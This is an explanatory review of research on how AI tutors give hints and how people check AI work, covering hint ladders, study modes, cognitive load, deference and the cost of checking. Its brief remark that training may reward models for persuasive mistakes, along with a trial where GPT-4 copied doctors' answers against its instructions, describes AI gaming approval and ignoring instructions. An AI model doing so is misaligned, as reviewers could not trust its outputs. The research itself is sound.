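Long before chatbots, programs such as Cognitive Tutors gave a more specific hint each time a pupil asked for help. Suppose a pupil is stuck on (x + 6)/4 = 5. The first hint might be a reminder that the aim is to get x on its own. The second would point to the division by 4, and the third would be to multiply both sides by 4. The last would give the new line, x + 6 = 20. A pupil who needs only the reminder can stop after the first hint.

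Many pupils keep asking for hints until the answer appears, then copy it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which learners who repeatedly did this tended to learn less. Some of these pupils only want to finish quickly. Others may keep clicking because the early hints don't help them, as when a pupil is told to "get x on its own" but doesn't know how. The link with poor learning may therefore be partly due to weaker pupils needing more hints.

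Cognitive Tutors later added a pause before the last hint, which discourages pupils from clicking through the hints but also makes those who are really stuck wait. The last hint can be useful because it shows a correct step in a problem the pupil has already thought about. A pupil who works out why the step is right can use it as a small worked example and gets much more from it than one who copies it and moves on.

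### How much AI assistants reveal by default

A hint ladder starts with very little information, but AI assistants tend to start near the most informative hints. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AI Assistants Overassist*, using 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A small language model played the student and wrote out its reasoning. Four more capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the teacher. They saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time, and at each point could either wait or send the student a single message.

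The teacher models stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted 98% of the time even on problems that the student model had solved without help. Uncertainty explains part of this tendency to interrupt. When the teacher models could read the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student model had solved.

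Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Among those who saw the reasoning bit by bit, people stepped in 74% of the time and the models 94%. People stepped in after seeing about three quarters of the reasoning, and the models after about a quarter. The models' messages gave away the full solution in 14% of cases and nearly did so in another 45%, compared with 5% and 30% for people.

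About a quarter of the models' messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the opposite. The help did not reliably improve the student model's answers to related new problems, but this is weak evidence about human learners, because a language model does not learn from reading a message the way a person does. The experiment is much better evidence about how assistants behave. Newer models may wait longer before intervening, but in this test a prompt to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference.

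### Five ways to limit a full answer

Designers have tried several ways to make an assistant reveal less, or to make learners ask for less.

| Limit | What triggers help | What the learner sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints only | A request for help | A question or the next idea, but never the full solution | Beginners cannot use the hints, and others get the answer elsewhere |
| Attempt first | An answer to the current step | Feedback, then a hint or the solution | The learner types anything to unlock help |
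| Fading | Progress on earlier problems | A solution with more and more steps missing | Steps disappear before the learner can supply them, or long after |
| Delayed help | A finished draft, or a set waiting time | The AI system's version, to compare with the learner's own | The learner spends longer and then adopts the AI version anyway |
| Friction or feedback | A request for the full answer | The full answer, after an extra request or with a comment on the practice missed | The learner ignores the comment |

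The last approach leaves the full answer available and is meant to change how often people ask for it. The others control what the assistant provides, so misjudging what the learner can do is more harmful.

### Tests of hints, attempts and delayed help

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three restricted ones. Each of 85 students and recent graduates used one of the four to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. The first restricted chatbot broke the problem into small steps and let people unlock a hint or the solution only after an attempt. The second asked them to explain its answers in their own words, and the third challenged them with counterarguments and common misconceptions.

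After the puzzle, people who had used the step-by-step chatbot showed much better understanding than those who had used the ordinary one (d = 1.14). The differences between the four groups' scores on the concept could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot also seemed to make people overconfident. Its users scored 1.90 out of 3 on the concept but rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5. Those who had to explain the answers back scored 2.36 and rated themselves slightly lower, at 4.32.

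However, some of the benefit could come from shorter answers or self-testing rather than from the limits. The ordinary chatbot gave a single long answer, while the restricted ones usually kept to a paragraph or two. Only the restricted ones offered summaries and quizzes. Most people never pressed the buttons for a hint or a solution, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an attempt unlocks a full answer.

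*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed help in an online graduate course with 97 students. Each student saw a faulty program beside a correct one and wrote a hint to help the faulty program's author fix it. Some worked alone, and some could open a hint by GPT-4 whenever they liked. The rest wrote their own hint first, then read GPT-4's and revised theirs.

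Students with delayed help wrote the best hints. 12.5% of their hints addressed none of the mistakes in the program, compared with 25% for students who had help on demand and about 45% for those who worked alone. Their advantage in overall hint quality was statistically significant only against the students who worked alone.

These scores measure performance rather than learning, because the students revised their hints after reading GPT-4's. A test at the end of the course is better evidence about learning. Among the 55 students analyzed, those with delayed help averaged 5.7 out of 10, the same as those who had worked alone, while those with help on demand averaged 4.75. This difference was not significant. A real one could exist, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

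Students with delayed help also took longer. In the first week, the typical student in that group spent 28 minutes on the task, versus 11 or 12 in the other two groups. The gap had nearly closed by the second week. Singh and colleagues think that comparing two hints probably increased cognitive load, but they did not measure it. When revising their hint, about 39% of the students with delayed help made it worse in some way, such as by giving away the full solution. The researchers collected the data in 2023 and deliberately included GPT-4 hints of varying quality, so a good current model would probably mislead students less often.

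### A test of partial help

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied how much of the work of note-taking an AI system took over, but didn't gradually reduce the help. Thirty University of Michigan students each watched three lectures of about nine minutes. They had a running transcript for one lecture, a short summary about every 15 seconds for another, and a block of structured notes every minute or two for the third. They could drag the text into their own notes or ignore it.

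Students understood the lectures best with the short summaries. On a test without their notes, they averaged 13.9 points with the summaries, 11.9 with the transcript and 10.3 with the structured notes. When they could consult their notes and revise their answers, they still scored highest with the summaries, averaging 15.3 points compared with 12.1 with the structured notes. The lower scores with structured notes therefore did not come only from students relying on the notes instead of remembering the material. The difference between the transcript and the structured notes is less certain than the advantage of the summaries.

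The students nevertheless liked the structured notes best. They found the notes easier to read than the transcript, but hardly easier than the summaries. Their ratings of overall mental effort did not differ significantly between the three. They also tended to feel that reading the structured notes had helped them understand, but their later edits suggest otherwise. They changed 40% of the summary points they had dragged into their own notes, but only 8% of the points from the structured notes.

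One explanation, based on research on generation, is that students who select and rewrite short summaries produce more of the notes themselves. But the summaries also arrived sooner, so students may have found it easier to connect a sentence with what the lecturer had just said than to absorb a large block a minute later. Chen and colleagues changed the amount and timing of help together, so their results support an intermediate level of help but do not show which change mattered. They also tested students right after each lecture, so the results do not show what students remembered later.

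### Leaving the answer available

Maier and colleagues tried to reduce requests for full answers without refusing any. They had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction problems in August 2026 and then take a six-question test alone. Four of the five groups had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if the person explicitly asked for it.

Two of these groups received feedback after every problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, then suggested something to notice about their own understanding. People in two groups earned points for each correct answer, with 10 for working alone or asking only for guidance, 5 for asking for an intermediate result, and 1 for asking for the full answer. The points had no monetary value. One group had both the feedback and the points.

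| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test. The feedback made people less likely to ask for full answers repeatedly, though it did not stop them from asking for a first one. After requesting one full answer, people with feedback requested another on the next problem 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those without it.

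The evidence for these benefits is borderline. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Their results (p = .026 and p = .030) would have narrowly missed the usual 5% limit in a two-sided test. Participants were also tested straight after practice. People with feedback scored about the same as those who had no assistant, so even if the benefit is real, the feedback may have prevented a small loss without adding to what people learned from practice.

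The points penalty discouraged people from using the assistant at all and did not improve their test scores. People could ask for guidance without risking the 10 points, but it may have seemed simpler not to ask for anything. Any system that penalises help may discourage people from asking for hints they need.

The group with only the assistant did not do significantly worse than the group without one, whereas Liu, Christian and colleagues found a loss in similar experiments with fractions. Maier and colleagues suggest that the results differed because their assistant gave the full answer only if people explicitly asked for it. Fewer than 40% of the people in their assistant-only group ever asked, while most of the AI users in one of the earlier experiments said they had mainly asked for answers. But AI users in the new experiment, unlike those in the earlier ones, also knew from the start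 that they would take the test alone, which may have given them a reason to practise.

### Study modes in general chatbots

The main chatbots now have modes for learners, including ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. Maier and colleagues say these modes emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning, which makes them most like the hints-only approach.

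Learners choose whether to use study modes, so a student who wants the finished solution to a homework problem can ask for it in an ordinary chat instead. This makes a study mode a weaker limit than a tutor that a school sets up for a lesson, as in the Turkish trial, where pupils could not choose which version they used. Even with a school's tutor, pupils can still open another chatbot at home.

Feedback could reach students who would never choose a study mode. Maier and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has just solved a student's fifth problem of the week on integration by parts, a calculus method that treats an expression as a product of two factors. Along with the solution, the assistant could point out that the student can set these problems up but has let the assistant choose which factor to differentiate. The student therefore gets less practice for the exam, so the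 assistant could offer a few problems on that step. Nobody has yet shown that such comments work over weeks of ordinary use, and students might learn to skip them.

### One algebra problem for two pupils

If worked examples help beginners, a tutor that never gives full solutions will teach some pupils badly. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey avoided the loss in exam scores, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the pupils had just watched their teacher solve examples on the board. Maier and colleagues also cite research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system.

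A beginner who can solve x + 6 = 20 may still struggle with the earlier example, (x + 6)/4 = 5, if they have never seen an equation with two operations to undo. A tutor that only gives hints might ask which operation to undo first. The beginner has no rule for deciding, and may subtract 6 from both sides, writing x/4 = −1 and then x = −4. If the tutor replies that this is wrong and asks another question, the beginner has to keep the equation, the failed attempt and the new question in mind. In Sweller's account, this kind of search uses up working memory.

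A full solution would help this pupil more. For (x + 6)/4 = 5, the tutor can show that multiplying both sides by 4 gives x + 6 = 20, and explain that this step comes first because the division applies to the whole of x + 6. Subtracting 6 then gives x = 14, and putting 14 back into the equation confirms it, since 20/4 = 5. For the next problem, (y + 3)/5 = 2, the tutor can give the line y + 3 = 10 and let the pupil find y = 7. The pupil can then solve (z − 1)/3 = 6 alone, and try a similar problem from memory the next day.

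An advanced pupil who has solved dozens of equations like (x + 6)/4 = 5 should see only the problem. If the pupil answers 14, the tutor can skip the explanation and move on to something harder. If the pupil answers −4, the tutor can suggest putting it back into the equation. The left side comes to 2/4 instead of 5, so the pupil knows there is a mistake and can look for it. A pupil who still cannot find it could compare the problem with x/4 + 6 = 5, where subtracting 6 first is correct and −4 is the right answer. The tutor should show the full solution only if this comparison doesn't help.

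The tutor also has to find out whether a pupil is a beginner or already knows the method. Asking for a short attempt first takes little time and would help distinguish the two, but a pupil in a hurry can pretend not to know the method to get the solution. If the tutor followed every full solution with a similar problem for the pupil to solve alone, pupils would have less reason to pretend, and real beginners would get the practice that made worked examples effective in the original experiments.

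## Which learning mechanisms also apply to checking AI work

An AI tutor holds back a solution so that the pupil can solve similar problems later, whereas a reviewer has to judge one output correctly now. A mechanism from research on learning applies to that judgment if it would still affect a reviewer who forgot everything an hour later. Working-memory limits would, because they concern how people process what is in front of them, but the generation effect would not, because it concerns what people remember.

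The last column of the table covers only the judgment a reviewer makes now. Its entries are predictions, and some have little direct evidence. Real reviewers remember earlier work, so mechanisms that affect only memory storage still matter for the judgments they make months later.

| Mechanism | What it depends on | Prediction for the reviewer's judgment now |
|---|---|---|
| Working-memory limits | Processing | Reviewers miss errors when too many elements interact |
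| Extraneous load from layout | Processing | Searching between windows leaves less capacity for checking |
| Generation, retrieval practice and spacing | Storage | No direct benefit |
| Expertise reversal | Processing, storage or both | Explanations that repeat what the reviewer knows may get in the way |
| Ease of reading | A feeling while reading | Fluent statements seem more likely to be true |
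| Worked examples | Storage, and a correct solution | No benefit until someone has established that the solution is correct |

### Working-memory limits

According to IEEE's reference page *Cognitive load*, "performance degrades and learning fails" when a task exceeds working memory. The failure to learn is the main harm to students, while the drop in performance harms reviewers' work because they can miss errors when overloaded.

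According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research done with AI, a researcher checking an AI contribution has to consider, among other things, the assumptions it introduces, the evidence for it and the effect an error would have on the rest of the work. These depend on one another, so the researcher cannot settle them separately. Even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which began as AI suggestions. Putting off the check makes this worse, because earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct.

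Some software developers say AI has increased their mental load for this reason. One of those interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "I need to look through the result line by line". Interviews can show how the work feels, but they don't measure how many errors people miss.

Layout should matter to reviewers as it does to students. A reviewer who reads a claim in one window and looks for its source in another has the same problem as a student whose geometry text is separate from the diagram. Showing the relevant passage beside the claim would remove the need to search. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) criticizes guidelines that tell users to "audit" and "double-check" AI outputs when the tools for doing so hardly exist. It calls for developers to take the mental demands on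 overseers as seriously as AI capabilities.

Reducing load will not prevent every mistake. In five experiments, people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying they did not know, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) concludes that some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. When accuracy earned money, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, so at least part of the problem was motivation, which a clearer layout would not fix.

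### What a line-by-line check saves and misses

In *Relations Between the Worked Example and Generation Effects*, Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller estimated that a beginner has to deal with 71 elements to simplify √2 sin(α + π/4) to sin α + cos α. If an AI system has already written out the solution, a reviewer can check each step by comparing the line before, the rule and the line after.

| Step | What the reviewer compares | Elements |
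|---|---|---|
| Apply the formula | Original expression (11), formula (16), new expression (19) | 46 |
| Insert the values | That expression (19), sine and cosine of π/4 (8) | 27 |
| Open the brackets | The elements counted for this step (17) | 17 |

This calculation is only an illustration. It rearranges an estimate made for learners and does not measure the load on real reviewers.

On this count, the reviewer never has to consider more than 46 elements together, about a third fewer than 71. The three steps total 90 elements because the 19-element expression appears in two of them, so checking line by line requires more reading overall but leaves fewer elements to consider at once. A reviewer who knows the formula as a single unit would have to consider only 31 elements in the hardest step. That is still far more than working memory can hold, but the reviewer can divide the step further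 by comparing one term at a time.

The saving depends on treating each step separately, so this method can miss errors that do not lie within a step, such as a wrong approach. In the car exercise, an AI system might write that distance is speed multiplied by time, so a car travelling at 2 kilometres per minute for 1 minute covers 2 × 1 = 2 kilometres. The formula is real and the arithmetic is correct. The reviewer will notice the mistake only by going back to the question, which says that the car reached that speed at the end of the minute.

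An AI solution can also omit a case. Suppose the task is to find every angle α from 0 to π for which sin α + cos α = 1. The AI system rewrites the left side as √2 sin(α + π/4), divides by √2, takes α + π/4 to be π/4 and reports that α = 0. Every line is true when α is 0, and substituting 0 into the equation confirms the answer. But the solution omits α = π/2, which also works.

To catch these errors, the reviewer also has to consider the solution as a whole. Before reading it, they could write down what the question asks and which cases a full answer should cover. This takes some knowledge of the subject. A reviewer with a schema for trigonometric equations expects a second angle, but a beginner has no reason to look for one.

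### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Producing an answer improves memory for it. *Relations Between the Worked Example and Generation Effects* lists earlier tests of this effect, which appeared in 35 of 38 studies that tested people after a delay or distraction and in 19 of 26 that tested them immediately. All these tests measured what people remembered. A reviewer who works out an answer may remember it better later, but this does not make their judgment more accurate during the review.

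Answering first could help for a different reason, because it gives the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the AI's. A reviewer who has calculated 1 kilometre for the car exercise and then reads 2 kilometres knows that at least one answer is wrong. A reviewer who reads the AI's solution first may follow its reasoning without ever doing the calculation.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 150 Spanish participants, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI system also rated the likelihood of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. To test whether the order mattered, half the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the rating, and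 half afterwards.

In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. The people who had judged first then saw the rating too, and had to confirm or change it. After this step, 43% of them were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright. Most who went wrong chose a "medium" likelihood of guilt.

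Wrong advice therefore undid most of the benefit of an independent judgment. An organisation that asks reviewers to answer first could record their answers and send disagreements to a second person, so that reviewers cannot simply overwrite what they first wrote.

Correct advice also helped people in the same experiment. In the two cases where the AI rating was correct, 63% of people who saw it first were right both times, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

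A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer statements, confirmed that wrong advice affects judgment. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI rating to guilt, people who had seen the rating put the likelihood of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not yet seen it.

Professionals who answer first also seem to resist good advice along with bad. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer agreed less with the AI system afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes similar under-reliance among people answering questions about long texts, who seemed to reject correct suggestions because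 they had already formed a strong opinion.

Whether answering first helps also depends on the time available. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read documents of varying reliability and write a reasoned decision about a civic problem. With 30 minutes, people who started without a chatbot wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents than those who had one from the start. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed, so they probably would not have noticed the effect. The study tested writing rather than checking, but a reviewer of a long report also has to remember what the sources say.

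*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage in having doctors answer before seeing an AI's analysis. Seventy doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4 designed to work with them. Those who saw its analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so there was less to gain from protecting them from its mistakes.

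The trial also showed that seeing the doctor's answers influenced the AI system's own. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but its answers matched them completely in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. Agreement between a reviewer and an assistant is weak evidence if either has copied the other, so neither should see the other's answer before giving its own.

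### Explanations that repeat what a reviewer knows

A full solution may harm knowledgeable students either because it gives them redundant text to process or because it takes away useful practice. The two explanations predict the same results in a classroom but different ones for expert reviewers. If redundant text takes up working memory, it should immediately make a reviewer's judgment slower or less accurate. If the harm comes only from missed practice, the text should have no immediate effect on the reviewer beyond the time spent reading it.

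A researcher could test this by giving experts and beginners the same AI outputs, with and without an explanation of the method, and counting the errors they catch. Until then, the redundancy explanation gives some reason to let experts skip background they already know.

However, reviewers can learn something about the output from an explanation even when they learn nothing about the subject. A physics teacher already knows that the average speed is half the final speed. But if the AI system used the whole final speed, the teacher can find the mistake most quickly by reading the step where it did so. Experts may therefore need less background, but they should still be able to see the system's steps.

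Pointing to the right place in a text can also help experts, who may know the subject but still overlook a sentence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people used AI hints well when a hint narrowed a long text to one possibility they could easily check, and that hints worked badly when checking them took too much effort.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Students who read a clear solution may overestimate how much they have learned. People also tend to find a statement more believable when it is easy to read, so reviewers can mistake a clear but wrong solution for a correct one. The wrong solution to the car exercise is easier to read than the right one because it only multiplies 2 by 1, while the right one has to explain why the average speed is half the final speed.

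These mistakes need different remedies. A closed-book test a week later would show the student how little they had learned. It would not help the reviewer, who could remember the wrong solution perfectly and still believe it. The reviewer has to check the solution against something outside it, such as a source or their own calculation.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined whether the length of AI answers affects how well people detect errors in them. Length alone made no reliable difference. People's accuracy depended mainly on whether the AI answer was correct and internally consistent. This suggests that a wrong answer is especially dangerous when it is internally consistent. Asking for shorter answers would not solve that problem.

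### Errors that nobody has pointed out

The biggest difference between worked examples and AI outputs is that worked examples are correct, so a student can safely put all their effort into understanding them. A reviewer has to understand an AI output while also questioning whether it is correct.

Training may also have rewarded AI models for whatever raters approved, including persuasive mistakes. The remaining errors would then be the ones reviewers are worst at noticing.

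Research on erroneous examples, which are solutions with deliberate mistakes for students to study, comes closer to the reviewer's task. In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) combined 177 effects from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct examples or problem solving. On average, students learned slightly more from erroneous examples (g = 0.136), enough to move a student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 55th percentile. Students benefited more when the materials explained the error or asked them to explain it.

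Reviewers lack this help. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a University of Maine at Presque Isle guide for lecturers, suggests asking students, "Why is this step wrong?" Someone must have found the wrong step before anyone can ask that question. The meta-analysis also measured how much students learned afterwards, which is different from how many errors they found.

Beginners struggle to find some kinds of error without help. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 novice students example programs with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. The students could find the syntax errors, but the logic errors were too difficult for them to detect and correct.

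This result fits the count for line-by-line checking. A reader can see a syntax error such as a missing bracket within one line of code. But if a program should add up a whole list and leaves out the last number, each line may look normal, and the reader has to work out how the lines interact. AI systems now rarely make syntax errors in ordinary programs, so the errors left for a human reviewer are mostly of this harder kind.

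Students in such experiments may also have an advantage over reviewers because they know from the exercise that there are mistakes to find. Someone who reviews the work of a good AI system may read many correct outputs in a row and has less reason to expect an error in the next one.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can do much of this checking. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Neither fatigue nor fluent prose affects the result. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, but they don't need to read the proof to know that it is correct.

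Mathematicians usually check a proof and come to understand it through the same careful reading. If a computer has checked the proof, they can accept it as correct without reading it, but they still need to study it to understand why the theorem is true or whether the method would solve another problem.

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has introduced rules to address a similar gap between producing work and understanding it. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. The committee worries that such authors won't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

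For the 2027 conference, authors therefore have to submit a 20 to 30 minute video explaining each paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and should be visible in the recording. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The video cannot correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof.

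The rule applies whether or not a computer has checked the proof. STOC 2026's *LLM feedback* programme offered authors an optional AI review of their mathematical rigour. A language model can overlook a mistake, so its approval, unlike a proof assistant's, does not settle whether the proof is correct.

The video is meant to show understanding, so the mechanisms that concern storage matter again. An author who prepares a talk from memory practises retrieval and may discover a step they cannot explain. But an author could also rehearse an AI-written script and perform it fluently without learning or understanding much of it. Live questions would be a better test, because the author could not prepare every answer in advance.

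Questions would also take far more of the reviewers' time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If each has a video of the recommended length, just watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours.

### A cognitive load framework for people and AI

*Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published attempt to extend cognitive load theory to work with AI. Fred Paas, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. The paper compares the limits of human working memory with those of AI systems, which can fail when a task exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

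Wang and colleagues argue that people and AI systems both have a limited workspace and group information into larger units. They also note differences, such as people's ability to monitor their own thinking. They propose "bounded agent complementarity", which means shifting work between the person and the AI system according to the load on each, and apply it to education, medicine and aviation.

The comparison between human working memory and a language model's context window has limits. According to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a paper on AI in medicine, human memory fades gradually, whereas a model loses earlier text abruptly once it falls outside the window. An expert can also treat a whole equation as one element, but the equation takes up the same space in a context window however familiar it is.

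Shifting work according to load would also require a reliable measure of load. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025), which applies the theory to AI systems themselves, acknowledges that researchers lack reliable scales for distinguishing the types of load. The types may also interact instead of adding up. An assistant that took over whenever a reviewer seemed overloaded might therefore do so just when the reviewer was thinking hard about a real problem.

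Sharing the load creates another problem for reviewers, because someone still has to check the part that the AI system takes over. In the trigonometry example, an assistant could check the first step, which has 46 elements, and leave the other two to the reviewer. The reviewer's peak load would fall to 27, but they would be deferring to the assistant on the most complex step. The assistant could instead suggest a test the reviewer can do alone, such as putting α = 0 into the first and last lines, which both come to 1. A match at one angle does not prove that the expressions are always equal, but a mismatch would have proved the solution wrong.

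## How much AI analysis a reviewer can check before deferring

A reviewer can run one quick test on one AI solution in a few seconds. But a reviewer with forty AI reports, each containing many claims, will at some point accept a claim without checking it. How much they check before this happens depends on why they stop. The three main explanations for stopping each imply a different remedy.

### Three explanations of deference

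A reviewer may defer to an AI for three reasons. The first is overload, when the reviewer tries to check the material but cannot hold enough of it in working memory at once. The second is a reasonable saving of effort, when the reviewer could check but thinks the likely benefit is too small to justify the work. The third is the influence of the AI's conclusion, when the reviewer looks at the evidence but interprets it to fit the answer they have already seen.

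| Explanation | Remedy | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Shorten or divide the material | Reviewers catch a larger share of errors in shorter material, with the same time per claim and the same pay |
| Saving of effort | Make checking cheaper or errors costlier | Reviewers catch more errors when they earn more for it |
| Being led by the conclusion | Hide the conclusion until the reviewer has judged | Reviewers catch more errors when they judge first, with the same time and pay |

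An organisation that picks the wrong remedy may achieve nothing. For example, a bonus does little for a reviewer who is already trying as hard as they can, and hiding the AI's conclusion is not much help when the reviewer has 300 pages to read in a morning.

Most results fit more than one explanation. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on preserving human skills, cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced readers of medical scans gave 79.7% correct ratings in one condition and 19.8% when the AI suggestion was wrong. The readers may have been swayed by the suggestion or may have skipped the work. The Spanish experiment with witness statements separates these explanations better, because some people who had already judged a case correctly changed their answer after seeing the wrong AI rating. They had already done the reading, so deferring to the AI saved them little effort.

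### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an AI output contains an error, d the chance that checking finds it, L the loss if the error is missed, and c the effort of checking, measured in the same units as L. On average, a check prevents a loss of p × d × L, so it is worth making when that is greater than c.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies this reasoning to short financial briefs. Each brief gives the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. Looking up one figure in a company's accounts takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right. If a full check finds every error, it saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600). The 27-minute check prevents an average of 60 minutes of correction per brief at an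 error rate of 10%, but only 12 minutes at 2%.

If checks catch only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 27 ÷ (0.7 × 600), or about 6.4%. Review is worthwhile less often when reviewers miss more errors, which is a reason to improve their tools and training before concluding that an output needs no review.

Professionals often catch far fewer than 70% of errors. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors. If reviewers of the financial briefs caught 44% of errors, the threshold would be about 10%, and if they caught 30%, it would be about 15%.

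The experts in *EduPanel* also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one correct brief in ten and each rejection wastes an hour, these false alarms add nearly six minutes to the average check. The experts also often recognised a bad assessment without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. In the cost rule, d must therefore be the chance that a check leads to a correction, which may be much lower than the chance that the reviewer notices something odd.

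### Forty briefs in six hours

Suppose a reviewer has six hours for forty briefs. That leaves nine minutes for each, enough for three of the nine lookups. A full check of all forty would take 18 hours.

The reviewer could instead check 13 briefs completely and approve the other 27 unread. If every brief is equally likely to contain an error, this catches about a third of the errors. Three lookups per brief would also catch a third if the reviewer chose figures at random, but a good reviewer first checks figures that seem odd. In Lijo's experiment, some drafts contained one planted error, and reviewers caught 32% of these errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Either way, the reviewer approves about 240 of the 360 figures without checking them.

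Whether six hours is enough depends on the error rate. If four of the briefs (10%) contain an error, a reviewer who does three lookups per brief will miss about two of them. Those misses waste around 1,250 minutes, while a full check would take 12 more hours, or 720 minutes, so the employer should allow more time. If only 2% of the briefs are wrong, the misses waste about 250 minutes on average, and the extra hours are not worth paying for.

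A partial check can be worth doing even when a full one is not. By Lijo's numbers, the first lookup takes 3 minutes and catches 32% of errors, so it is worth doing once the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. At a 3% error rate, the best plan is to look up only one figure in each brief.

However, Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, not people. Its instructions stated how much time a lookup took and how much an escaped error would waste. It nearly always checked either every figure or none. When told that 2% of drafts were wrong, it made no lookups in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. In another test, 30% of drafts were wrong but the instructions put the rate at 3%. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief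 but wasted 135 minutes through escaped errors. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified did not solve the problem.

These results illustrate how much a wrong estimate of p can harm a reviewer who follows the rule. People might not follow it so closely, because they get tired, they seldom know the error rate, and nobody tells them exactly how bad an error would be.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

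The best evidence that people also weigh effort against benefit comes from maze experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its suggestion, while others also saw the path it had taken as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall somewhere.

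The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, and people could solve the small ones easily without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, highlighting reduced over-reliance because following a coloured line is much less work than searching for a route. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right, up") did not help, presumably because readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

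In a small exploratory study, the researchers made the errors obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

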